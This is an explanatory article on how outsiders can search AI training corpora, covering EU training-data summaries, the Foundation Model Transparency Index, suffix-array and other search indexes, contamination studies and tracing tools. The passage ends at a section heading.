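# Searchable training data: how outsiders can query the text and images that AI models learn from

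## What counts as searchable access to training data

Searchable training data is text or images that people outside an AI company can query to find out what a model learned from. A user enters a sentence, a name or a web address on a web page, or sends it through a programming interface, and gets back the matching passages or a count of them. This is queryable access, which doesn't require a copy of the data. Direct access means outsiders can obtain or read the dataset itself, usually by downloading it.

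Most of this data belongs to the pretraining corpus, the large collection of text or captioned images on which a developer first trains a model. Later stages of training use other material, such as example conversations, so even a complete search of the pretraining corpus does not cover everything a model has learned from. Developers measure text in tokens, the words or parts of words into which software splits text before a language model processes it. IBM reported training recent models in its Granite family on 12 trillion tokens each. At about four characters per token, a rule of thumb for English, that is roughly 48 terabytes of plain text. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need nearly 70,000 years to read it all.

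If a company put a corpus of that size online for anyone to download, a novelist who wanted to know whether her book was in it could not fit the files on her laptop. If she rented the storage, a program reading 500 megabytes a second would take about 27 hours to search the text once, and she would have to run it again to look for her second book. Engineers can split the work across many machines, but the practical remedy is a search index, a data structure built in advance so that a query doesn't have to read the whole corpus. Building one takes money and skill that novelists, journalists and privacy regulators seldom have, so most people with a question about training data would need someone else to answer it, even if they could download the data.

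### Four degrees of openness

The most limited form of disclosure is a written summary, a few pages that name the main sources and give the data's approximate size. A search interface lets outsiders query the corpus and see what matches, but they cannot browse material they did not search for. In a supervised inspection, selected outsiders, such as auditors or researchers, examine the data itself under the developer's rules. A full download gives recipients all the data, and the developer can no longer control what they do with it.

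This order follows how much of the data an outsider may see, which is a poor guide to how many people get an answer. IBM keeps its training data in an internal store with access controls and an audit trail. It has admitted one independent outsider, the audit firm Schellman, which examined the company for certification under ISO 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. This gave Schellman deeper access than any search box would. But the novelist cannot hire Schellman to look for her book, and a public search page would serve her well enough even if it limited each query to ten results.

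### Why the EU's summaries do not answer specific questions

Written summaries are the only degree of openness that the law now requires of many developers. California and the European Union have both passed laws that oblige AI companies to summarise their training data (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*). The European duty comes from Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act and covers general-purpose models, including those released under open licences. Companies must fill in the standard form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

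The form requires less information than its name might suggest. To report the amount of text, a company ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. The middle box spans a ten-thousandfold range. The company must name and link to each large public dataset it used, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind. For material licensed from rightsholders, it only has to state whether it used any and what type of content it was. It must also list the top 10% of internet domains its own crawlers took pages from, by amount of content collected. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

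If a copy of the novelist's book is on an obscure website, the domain probably falls in the 90% that the company need not list, so she can't conclude anything from its absence from the list. If the book is on a large site that is listed, she learns that the company used material from that site, but not whether it used her pages. A man who wants to know whether a model learned from an old forum post about his divorce can't find out from the form either.

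The Commission intended this. The act requires only a "summary", and the Commission reasoned that listing specific works would go beyond a summary. It also wanted to protect trade secrets about how companies choose and mix their data. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, will not check whether a company used a particular work. As a partial substitute, the Commission recommends that companies tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped and trained on protected works from a given domain that the summary leaves out. This comes closest to a search, but it is voluntary, the company runs the query, and the rightsholder has to trust the reply. It also doesn't help the man with the forum post, because it concerns works that rightsholders themselves put online.

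A summary can still be useful if it names a public dataset precisely, because an outsider can then search that dataset. Companies have rarely been so precise. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin reviewed the summaries available when enforcement began in August 2026 and published its findings in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It found that most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that grows by periodic snapshots, but didn't give the version, so nobody can tell which pages were in the snapshot. No provider named the specific websites it crawled, although the form has a field for them.

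The number of summaries has grown. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five by 12 January 2026. The running list in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* has since reached 80. The lab also lists 46 models for which it believes a summary is due but could find none. It grades each summary for transparency and, separately, for usefulness to people who want to act on it. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, while one from the small French developer Pleias got an A+ on both. The summaries may improve, since the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But even a summary that met every requirement of the form would not answer the novelist's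 question.

There is still a case for summaries. They cover every stage of training, and companies must publish them even for models whose data they will never open. Warso and Keller, in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), doubted that summaries would tell individuals whether a company had used their data, but thought they could improve public understanding of how companies build these models. That seems right, though improving public understanding is a different purpose from letting people search the data.

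### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index defines access

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to score developers on access to their data. A team led by Stanford researchers published it in 2023, 2024 and December 2025, rating companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. "Foundation model" is the team's term for a large model that many products can be built on.

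*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) gave two of its original 100 points to data access. One of these, indicator 18, "Queryable external data access", covered whether outsiders had "queryable access to the data used to build the model". A developer could earn the point through "any reasonable mechanism", such as direct access to the data, an interface for querying it, or a programme in which the developer inspects outsiders' requests. The developer could limit the number of queries or who could make them, as long as it disclosed the limits and still allowed a reasonable amount of access. It could also withhold specific parts of the data if the scorers accepted its justification.

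Indicator 19, "Direct external data access", was stricter, requiring that outsiders be able to reach the data "without any form of gating from the developer". Bommasani and colleagues could still award the point if a developer justified withholding certain parts or keeping out "unauthorized external entities". Keeping out unauthorised people seems to require some form of gate, so the rule is best read as a strong presumption against gating.

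Direct access is one of the mechanisms that satisfy indicator 18, so a plain download earns both points. A developer could score for "queryable" access by uploading its corpus as several thousand compressed files with no means of searching them, by running an excellent public search engine without releasing any files, or by handling researchers' requests through an application process. A point on indicator 18 therefore shows only that outsiders had some reasonable way to query the data, if necessary with their own tools. It doesn't show that a search tool exists, although the indicator's name suggests one.

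The team kept the same indicators in 2024 but rewrote the list for the third edition. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) replaces the old pair with a single indicator, "External data access". A company earns the point if a third party has direct access to the data used to build the model. Under the full scoring notes, which the team publishes beside each company's answers in the transparency reports, the third party must be "financially independent of the developer", and the company must name at least one. The scorers may overlook restrictions on "narrowly-scoped parts of the data" if the company justifies them.

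A public search page alone would probably not earn the point. The notes do not mention search interfaces, so this is an inference from the indicator's wording. In 2023 the team listed "direct access to the data" and "an interface to query the data" as separate mechanisms, and the new indicator keeps only the phrase "direct access". A company must also name at least one entity that has access, which is hard to do when the page's visitors are anonymous. When the developer AI21 answered that no third party had direct access, the scorers cited this rule and gave it zero. If a university held a copy of the corpus in order to run the search page, the developer could name the university and would earn the point because of that copy.

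Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes the revision as raising the bar on several indicators so that disclosures "provide useful information". The revision made the data access point harder to earn for a developer that offers only a search tool, but easier for one that admits a single auditor, an arrangement that would hardly have counted as ungated access under the old indicator 19. IBM, the only company to grant outside access according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, earned its point for Schellman's audit. (It also named Red Hat, but Red Hat is an IBM subsidiary and so not financially independent.) IBM does not distribute the data to the public, citing licensing restrictions. It gives everyone else a list of the datasets it used and where to find the public ones, which is more useful than the audit to someone who wants to search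 for a particular text. The Index has a separate indicator for such lists, "Data replicability".

### Three borderline cases

The table applies the written rules to three arrangements that a reader might loosely call "open" or "searchable". The verdicts are inferences from those rules, not scores from the Index's team.

| Arrangement | Queryable access (2023, 2024) | Direct access (2023, 2024) | External data access (2025) | Can the public search it? |
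|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer offers a download but no search page | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it names an independent recipient | Only once someone builds an index |
| The developer has an index that only its own staff can query | No | No | No | No |
| An outsider runs a search page over a corpus that the developer never confirmed using | No | No | No | Yes, but perhaps not the model's data |

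When a developer offers its data as a download, its score is too generous in one sense, because it has built nothing that an ordinary person can use. But anyone, such as a research group, can index the files and open a search page without asking permission, and the developer cannot later switch that page off.

The internal index fails every test, however good it is, because outsiders cannot query it. The developer could change this without releasing any data. If it accepted outside queries under published rules and returned the results, it would have a fair claim to the 2023 point for queryable access, because Bommasani and colleagues expressly allowed access through the developer. The European Commission's voluntary request procedure offers a weaker form of such access. That procedure alone would probably not justify the point, since the reply concerns a whole internet domain and shows none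 of the text.

The unconfirmed corpus is the case most likely to mislead, because the search page works and a visitor can type in a sentence and find it. But all three indicators concern the data that a developer used to build its model, and nobody outside the company knows whether the corpus is that data, partly overlaps with it, or doesn't overlap at all. The vague references to Common Crawl in the EU summaries routinely create this situation, because an outsider can search one of the snapshots without knowing whether the model's developer used that one. If the developer published a statement naming the corpus and version, the same page would probably satisfy the 2023 definition of queryable access, since nothing in the scoring notes requires the developer to run the interface itself.

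## How a training corpus is made searchable

The builders of a corpus search page must decide what counts as a match. An exact search returns only passages that contain the query string as typed, so it can give a precise count, including zero. A fuzzy search ranks passages by shared words or similar meaning, which suits people who don't know the exact wording. Exact, fuzzy, and image searches each need a different kind of index.

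### Exact search with a suffix array

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe a search engine of the same name that uses a suffix array to search for exact phrases of any length. A table listing every phrase in the corpus with its count would also allow exact search, but it becomes enormous as the phrases get longer. They estimated that for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of five-token phrases would take up 28 terabytes, and it still couldn't count a phrase of six tokens.

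A suffix is everything from a given word to the end of the text. "To be or not to be" has six words, numbered 0 to 5, and therefore six suffixes. Sorting them alphabetically gives this order:

| Place | Suffix | Starting position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | be | 5 |
| 2 | be or not to be | 1 |
| 3 | not to be | 3 |
| 4 | or not to be | 2 |
| 5 | to be | 4 |
| 6 | to be or not to be | 0 |

The suffix array is the last column read downwards, [5, 1, 3, 2, 4, 0]. Sorting puts suffixes that begin with the same words next to each other, so every occurrence of a phrase falls in one unbroken stretch of the list. Suffixes that begin with "to be" fill the last two places, so the phrase occurs twice, at positions 4 and 0. To count a phrase in a corpus of any size, a program only has to find the first and last places in its stretch.

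The program finds each end of the stretch of matching suffixes by binary search. It compares the query with the suffix in the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeats this with the rest. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes about 41 comparisons for each end. Doubling the size of the corpus adds one comparison at each end, whereas reading the whole text would take twice as long.

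The index takes up a lot of disk space. Infini-gram stores each token in two bytes and each entry of the suffix array in five. At seven bytes per token, the index for RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, takes about 10 terabytes. Liu and colleagues built it in about 48 hours on one machine with 128 processors and a terabyte of memory. Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, needed 61 hours to build an infini-gram index for another corpus of about the same size, so under three days is a fair estimate for indexing a corpus this large.

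Once the index exists, counting a phrase's occurrences takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The phrase's length hardly affects the time, because the program spends most of it fetching data from disk rather than comparing text. In tests on RedPajama, Liu and colleagues measured 20 milliseconds for a two-token phrase and 19 for a thousand-token phrase. They had split the corpus into eight parts, which the program searches at the same time before adding up the counts. Each entry in the suffix array also gives the position of a match, so the program can go straight to the passage and display it.

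The public can query infini-gram on a web page or through a programming interface. According to *API Endpoint*, the documentation for that interface, the largest indexes hold 4.6 trillion tokens and cover the training data of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The documentation also explains that infini-gram matches whole tokens, so a query for "a" counts the word "a" and ignores the letter inside other words. Users can join phrases with AND, but by default the phrases must be within 100 tokens of each other. If one of them has more than 50,000 matches, the program estimates the joint count from a random sample of documents, and the estimate can be zero even for a pair as ordinary as "birds AND oil". This sampling does not affect searches for a single phrase, where a zero is an exact count.

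### A smaller index for larger corpora

At seven bytes per token, an infini-gram index of DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web pages with 4.3 trillion tokens, would take up about 30 terabytes. The same research group's infini-gram mini indexes that corpus in 7.5 terabytes, about a quarter of the space and 45% of the size of the text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Infini-gram mini* that the index averaged 44% of the text's size across all the corpora they indexed.

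They achieved this with an FM-index, a structure that biologists widely use to search DNA sequences. It compresses the text while indexing it. Its core is the Burrows-Wheeler transform, a reversible reshuffling of the text. To produce it for "to be or not to be", a program goes down the sorted list of suffixes and writes out the word that stands just before each one: to, to, or, be, not, and a blank for the suffix that starts the text. (A real index adds an end marker, which this example leaves out.)

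The program uses this new column to match the query backwards, from its last word to its first. To count "to be", it starts with the suffixes that begin with "be", which are in places 1 and 2. The new column has "to" in both places, so the count is again 2. To extend the query to "not to be", the program relies on the transform keeping each "to" in the new column in the same order as the suffixes that begin with "to". The first "to" therefore leads to place 5 and the second to place 6. The new column has "not" in place 5 and the blank in place 6, so "not to be" occurs once.

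A program can also rebuild the original text from the column by repeating the backward step, so the index doesn't have to store the text separately. Infini-gram mini compresses the column by giving frequent characters shorter codes. It also stores only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and works out the others when a query needs them. Xu and colleagues calculate that storing almost none of these entries could shrink the index to 26% of the text's size, but searches would slow down further.

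Searches in infini-gram mini are much slower than in the original infini-gram. The program takes one backward step for each character of the query, and each step involves reading from scattered places on the disk. In Xu and colleagues' tests, counting a string of up to ten characters took at most 0.4 seconds, but counting one of 1,000 characters took 8 seconds in one Common Crawl snapshot and 25 in DCLM-baseline. Displaying 3,000 characters of a matching document took up to 4.5 seconds, because the program has to rebuild the text one character at a time. Speed also depends on the equipment. Yoneda and colleagues found that infini-gram mini, running on a machine with fast local drives, answered 95% of short queries over 273 billion tokens within 152 milliseconds. Even a 25-second wait is tolerable for a novelist checking one sentence, but it may not be for a researcher checking a million test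 questions.

The smaller index has made much larger collections searchable. Xu and colleagues indexed 83 terabytes of text in 99 days on a single machine, and 137 such machines could have done the work in 19 hours. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte, would take 1,200 machine-days. infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* lists ten public indexes, including the monthly Common Crawl snapshots from January to July 2025.

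Infini-gram mini searches characters instead of tokens, so a query can begin or end in the middle of a word. The characters must match exactly, including capitals, and a query with a straight apostrophe will not find text with a curly one. Users also cannot search for two phrases that occur near each other, because the program would have to locate every match for both, which takes too long.

### Fuzzy search by shared words

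An exact search is of little use to someone who remembers what a passage was about but not its wording. Fuzzy search usually relies on an inverted index, which lists the places where each word occurs, like the index at the back of a book. For "to be or not to be", the entries, with positions counted from 0, are "be" (1, 5), "not" (3), "or" (2) and "to" (0, 4). A program can use these lists to collect every passage that shares a word with the query, and then rank the passages.

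*The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) describes a search engine for ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte corpus in 46 human and 13 programming languages that the research collaboration BigScience assembled to train its model BLOOM. The tool's developers cut its documents into 2.2 billion snippets of at most 128 words and ranked them with BM25, a standard scoring formula. A snippet scores higher the more of the query's words it contains. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the last, and longer snippets are marked down to offset their greater chance of containing the words. BM25 ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same results, and it doesn't recognise synonyms.

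The tool had 13 indexes, mostly one per language, with a total size of 2.5 terabytes. The index for Indic languages was ten times the size of its text, while the English one was less than twice as large as its text. Visitors could choose a language, search all of them or let the tool detect the query's language. If they put the query in double quotation marks, the tool switched to an exact search, which used a suffix array over the entire corpus and reported the total number of matches.

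BigScience did not want people to copy the corpus through the search page, so in both modes the tool displayed only short snippets, with a link to the original web page where the records included one. It also replaced the email addresses and other personal details it detected with coloured labels. A person could still search for their own email address and see the surrounding passage, but a stranger browsing the same passage would see a label in place of the address. The masking relied on pattern-matching software, and Piktus and colleagues acknowledged that it could miss some details.

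Elasticsearch, a widely used commercial search engine, also builds inverted indexes, and the Allen Institute for AI's What's In My Big Data uses it to search several corpora. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train the Swiss open model Apertus. The search ignores capitals and accents, and it reduces words to their stems, so that "changes" can match "change". It matches words in order, but users can allow gaps between them. With no gap, a search for "climate change" finds only those two words side by side. With a gap of one word it also finds "climate and change", and with two, "climate action and change".

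The indexes ranged from 1.1 to 2.8 times the size of the text. Indexing 12.7 terabytes of English text took 144 hours, while 2.7 terabytes of text in other European languages took 408 hours. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater complexity of multilingual text, but language probably explains only part of it, because the European run also removed duplicates while indexing, which they found slowed the work.

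The whole project, including trial runs and test searches, used 7,741 hours of machine time, less than 0.1% of the computing power used to train Apertus. For a developer that can afford to train a model, indexing the data adds very little computing. An outsider would find it harder to get those hours, since the machines belonged to Alps, then one of the ten fastest supercomputers in the world. The team published its code, but the paper provides no page where the public can search the index.

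### Matching words with similar meanings

SoftMatcha 2 combines a suffix array with word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together. It can find phrases that differ from the query by a replaced, added or missing word. Such a search is difficult because there are so many possible phrases. If each word of a ten-word query has 20 near-synonyms, a program that tried every combination would have to look up more than ten trillion phrases.

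Yoneda and colleagues avoid searching for every combination of similar words by checking the corpus after each word. For "olympics gold medal", the program first lists words similar to "olympics" and discards any that the corpus doesn't contain. It extends each remaining word with words similar to "gold", discards the pairs that never occur, and then does the same with "medal". Most combinations don't occur in the corpus, so the program discards them early. With this and two other shortcuts, each extra token in the query multiplied the number of lookups by 2.3 on average, compared with 5.2 without them.

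To score a phrase, the program compares it with the query word by word. Each pair of words has a similarity *c*, which is 1 for identical words, and the score for the phrase is

1 − log_β(Σ(β^(1 − *c*) − 1) + 1), with β = 10,000,

where Σ adds up the results for all the pairs. The least similar pair largely determines the score. "Gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63 and "medal" and "medals" one of 0.85, which gives "bronze medals" a score of 0.62 against "gold medal". The program then lowers the score for each added or missing word, by very little for words such as "the" and by more for words that carry information.

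In one published example, an exact search for "olympics gold medalist" in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, finds 838 matches but misses 95,816 occurrences of "olympic gold medalist". SoftMatcha 2 finds both phrases. However, it also ranks "olympics silver medalist" above "olympic gold medallist", although silver is a different medal and "medallist" is only the British spelling. Words that appear in similar contexts can have similar vectors even when their meanings differ, so a person still has to read the results.

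The program completed 95% of such searches within 278 milliseconds. It is also faster than infini-gram at exact search (0.34 milliseconds versus 11) because it keeps a coarse outline of the sorted list in memory and reads the disk only once per lookup. In exchange, the index covers phrases only up to a fixed maximum length and takes up 21.6 terabytes, including the text, about twice the size of infini-gram's. Building it took 54 hours. Because the program compares single words, it does not treat "U.S." and "United States" as equivalent.

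### Searching for images

Have I Been Trained, a website from the company Spawning, let artists look for their work in LAION-5B, a dataset of links to 5.85 billion captioned images that developers have used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains that the dataset contains only the links and captions, so each developer downloads the images from those links before training.

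The site relied on CLIP, a model that turns a picture or a piece of text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers or more. CLIP was trained on captioned images, so its embedding of a cactus picture is close to its embedding of the words "a cactus in a pot". To search, the program computes the query's embedding and looks for the nearest ones among the dataset's image embeddings, which were computed in advance. Comparing the query with all 5.85 billion would be slow, so a nearest-neighbour index typically sorts the embeddings into groups beforehand. The program then checks only the most promising groups, so it can occasionally miss a close match.

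LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, published such an index for a large version of CLIP and announced it in *CLIP-RETRIEVAL UPDATE* (2023). This version of CLIP produces 1,024 numbers per image. At two bytes per number, the embeddings for the whole dataset would take up about 12 terabytes before compression, roughly as much as infini-gram needs for RedPajama.

Visitors to Have I Been Trained could upload a picture, type a description or enter the address of a website to see which of its images were in the dataset, according to Xataka On's *‘Have I Been Trained?’ Is a Site That Helps You Find Out*. Uploading a picture has a good chance of turning up cropped or resized copies, because their embeddings are similar. But a nearest-neighbour search can't show that a picture is absent from the dataset, because it always returns the closest match it can find. The artist has to judge whether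 the result is her painting or merely looks like it. Searching by website is more definite, but it misses copies of her work that other people posted elsewhere.

Another problem is that the file behind a link can change. In Spawning's example, a link that led to a picture of a cactus when LAION compiled the dataset might later lead to a picture of a platypus. An artist may therefore see a different picture from the one a developer downloaded, or none at all if the website has removed it.

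### Which method suits which question

The table compares the six tools, with the most recent dated evidence of whether the public can use them.

| Tool | What the user enters | What it misses | Size of index and work to build it | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infini-gram | A phrase of any length, or phrases joined by AND or OR | Any change of wording or spelling | 10 TB for 1.4 trillion tokens; two to three days | Interface documented in June 2026 |
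| infini-gram mini | A string of any length | The same; it also cannot combine phrases | 44% of the text; 99 days for 83 TB | Interface documented in July 2026 |
| ROOTS Search Tool | Words, or an exact phrase in quotation marks | Synonyms | 2.5 TB for 1.6 TB of text, plus a suffix array | Out of service in May 2026 |
| Apertus index | A phrase, with gaps if wanted | Synonyms, and the 43% of tokens not in the index | 1.1 to 2.8 times the text; 7,741 machine-hours | No public page |
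| SoftMatcha 2 | A short phrase | Rewordings that span several words | 21.6 TB for 1.4 trillion tokens; 54 hours | Demonstration over about 100 billion tokens, 2026 |
| Have I Been Trained | A picture, a description or a web address | Pictures whose links have changed | About 12 TB of embeddings before compression | Under maintenance in April 2026 |

In May 2026, the ROOTS tool's page displayed only an error message. A user had asked on its discussion board, BigScience's *roots-search*, whether it was "down for good". An *Initiative profile* in a catalogue of data-licensing projects described Have I Been Trained as under maintenance. The two infini-gram services seem more likely to be working, but documentation can stay online after a service has stopped, so sending a query is the surest check.

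If the search tools respond, a novelist can get a useful answer in a few seconds. She should choose a distinctive sentence of ten or more words without apostrophes or quotation marks, and try several in case one differs between editions. The man looking for his old forum post will have more trouble if he remembers it only roughly. SoftMatcha 2 would suit him best, but its public demonstration covers about a fortieth as much text as infini-gram's largest index. For now, to search trillions of tokens, he has to recall a few consecutive words exactly.

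## What a search can and cannot show

A search can establish that the novelist's sentence is in a corpus. A match is much weaker evidence that her book is in the data, that a model learned from it, or that a particular answer came from it. Finding no match is also weak evidence that the model never saw the book.

### From a match to "this is in the data"

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, examined ten English corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. Besides searching the text, they ran separate counting programs over every document. One program, for example, found duplicates by computing a short fingerprint of each document and counting the documents with matching fingerprints.

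A thousand matches for a sentence may be a thousand copies of one page, because training datasets contain many duplicates. More than 60% of the documents in The Pile, a 1.4-terabyte collection, had at least one identical copy in the same dataset. So did about half of those in RedPajama and in LAION-2B-en, a set of English image captions. The Pile's builders had repeated some sources on purpose, but other duplicates were clutter, such as the caption "Front Cover", which appeared about a million times in LAION-2B-en.

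Elazar and colleagues also searched for personal details, using patterns that match the format of email addresses and phone numbers. They estimated that mC4-en, the largest of the ten corpora, contained 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers. When they checked 100 random matches of each kind by hand, 92% of the email addresses were genuine but only 66% of the phone numbers were. In LAION-2B-en, only 7% of the apparent phone numbers were genuine, and the rest were other digits that fit the pattern.

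Researchers also search training data for questions from benchmarks, the standard tests they use to compare models, because a model trained on those questions may recall the answers instead of working them out. This overlap is called benchmark contamination. Elazar and colleagues checked 82 test sets against four corpora and counted a question as contaminated if all the parts of its input appeared in a single document. They reported that 67 did not appear in any of the four corpora. Of the other 15, eight had more than half of their questions in RedPajama, and one, a test of cause and effect called COPA, appeared there in full.

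Xu and colleagues used infini-gram mini for a larger study of 24 benchmarks. They cut each test item into overlapping strings of 50 characters, with a new string starting at every word, and calculated

η = (strings that occur at least once in the corpus) ÷ (all strings in the item).

An item counted as "dirty" if η was at least 80% and "suspicious" if it was between 20% and 80%. The strings don't have to occur in the same document, so a high η alone doesn't prove that the whole item appeared on one page.

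The highest figure was for SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. Xu and colleagues sampled 1,000 of its items and found that 40.1% were dirty in DCLM-baseline. The share varied greatly between corpora, from 2.7% in one Common Crawl snapshot from early 2025 to 33% in another. These figures are easy to misread because, for tests that give the model a passage to read, they searched for the passage and not the question. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which many websites copy, so a passage could be in the training data even if the test itself is not.

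MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, provides better evidence of leaked questions because the team searched for the questions themselves. They found 27.7% of them dirty in DCLM-baseline. The team then had a language model read the matching documents and sort the dirty items from all the benchmarks. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the dirty items appeared with the question and correct answer exactly as in the benchmark, and 10.9% appeared without the answer. About 1% were false alarms, such as the question "Where do you buy vegetables?", which the search matched to a conversation about somebody being late.

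Contamination also depends on how recent the corpus is. None of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, was dirty in The Pile (text up to 2020) or DCLM-baseline (up to 2022), but three were dirty in a crawl from January 2025. People post test questions online, quote them in papers and reuse them in quizzes, so a test that is clean in an old corpus may be dirty in a newer one.

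These findings about corpora apply to a model only if it trained on the same version of the corpus. Elazar and colleagues could name such a model for only three of their ten corpora. For six, the best-known model had used a different version or private data, and they listed no model for the last one.

In September 2022, an artist known as Lapine used the public search page Have I Been Trained to look for herself in LAION-5B. She found two photographs of her face that a doctor had taken in 2013, according to The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample*. She had signed a form that allowed their use only in her medical records. The doctor died in 2018, and she suspected that someone had stolen the pictures afterwards. The technology site Ars Technica confirmed her find and discovered thousands of similar patient photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Private medical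 record photos spotted in biometrics training dataset*.

Image search can return lookalikes, but Lapine recognized her own face and medical photographs. Her find proves that LAION-5B linked to the photographs, but not that any particular developer downloaded them.

### From a match to "the model learned this"

A match shows that two pieces of text are the same, but not that the model changed by learning from the training text or that the text influenced an answer. A training text influences an answer if the model would have answered differently without it. OLMoTrace, the tool that comes closest to connecting answers with training data, looks only for matches.

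Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it works for the OLMo models. A user puts a question to the model and turns on tracing, and the program processes the finished answer in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer matching stretch. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half.
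2. It keeps the most unusual stretches. It multiplies together how frequent each token is in the training data, and the lowest products win, which favours long stretches with rare words. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, so an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the team's tests, leaves 23.
3. It fetches up to ten passages from the training data for each stretch, chosen at random if there are more.
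4. It merges stretches that overlap and passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, using the user's question and the model's answer as the query, and colours them by relevance.

An answer contains thousands of possible stretches, but the first step needs only one lookup per starting point because the training data is in a suffix array. The program takes everything from a given word to the end of the answer and finds where it would belong in the sorted list. The longest match starting at that word must be in one of the two entries next to that place. The first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds for 98 conversations, with training data of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

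Liu and colleagues also rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3. For a question about the symptoms of breast cancer, a passage about heart attacks would score 0, one about cancer in general 1, one about a side effect of breast cancer treatment 2, and one about a symptom of breast cancer 3. A human expert's scores averaged 1.90 for the top-ranked documents and 1.43 for the top five. The team then adjusted the settings using scores from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which agreed fairly well with the expert's. With the final settings, GPT-4o's scores averaged 1.82 for the top-ranked documents and 1.50 for the top five. Of the top-ranked documents, 63% were scored 2 or 3. The rest, from more than a third of the conversations, shared exact words with the answer but weren't properly about the same thing.

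Even a relevant document may not be the source of a model's answer. Liu and colleagues warn that users should not assume the retrieved documents had "a causal effect" on the answer, or treat them as evidence that it is true. They chose exact matching partly on the assumption that texts with the same wording are likely to influence the answer, but they tested the documents' relevance, not their influence.

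Some matches are coincidences. If 4.6 trillion tokens were shuffled at random, a phrase of six words that each make up 1% of the text would still appear four or five times, because the probability of it starting at any given place is 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion. Real writing isn't random, and everyday phrases recur far more often than that. If each of the six words makes up only one token in 100,000, the probability falls to one in 10³⁰ and coincidence is no longer a sensible explanation, which is why OLMoTrace gives priority to rare words.

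A rare phrase can still have many sources. When an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, OLMoTrace matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Bilbo shouts that line in the first *Hobbit* film, and fans have quoted it ever since. The model could have learned it from any one of the pages that quote it, or from all of them together.

To measure influence directly, researchers would have to remove a text from the training data, train the model again and compare the answers. Nobody can afford to do this for every document, so they estimate the result with influence functions. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula for the influence of a training text *z* on a model's handling of a query *q*:

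influence(*z*, *q*) = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

L is the model's error in predicting a text. The gradient ∇L measures how that error changes with each of the model's internal settings, and H⁻¹ corrects for how these changes affect one another. The result is large when training on *z* adjusts the model in a direction that also improves its predictions for *q*, even if the two texts have no phrases in common.

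A search for matching words and an estimate of influence can pick out different documents. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared BM25, a word-matching search, with their own influence method, TrackStar, on 5,415 facts such as the country in which a college is located. BM25 was better at finding sentences that stated the fact. TrackStar's texts had more influence, which they measured by training the model for one more step on each retrieved text and checking how much more likely it became to give the right answer. Many of TrackStar's texts stated the fact, but others only mentioned similar names or the same kind of relationship. The two kinds of result became more similar as models grew larger and trained on more text, so matching may be a better guide to influence in today's models than in the ones they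 tested.

Influence functions assume that training has reached a point of minimum error, which it rarely does in practice. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three versions by training small models with and without sentences that had a particular property, such as a reflexive pronoun ("himself"). High-scoring texts were relevant on average but didn't always have the property. Checking such estimates also takes a lot of computing. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, the retraining took about 5,700 GPU hours. TrackStar covered a corpus of 160 billion tokens, about a thirtieth of what OLMoTrace searches.

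The novelist can run a simpler test by giving the model the opening of a distinctive paragraph from her book and checking whether it continues word for word. If it does, and the paragraph is in the training data, she has good evidence that the model memorised her text, but she can't tell which copy it learned from. If the model doesn't reproduce the paragraph, it may still have learned from the book.

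### From no match to "the model never saw this"

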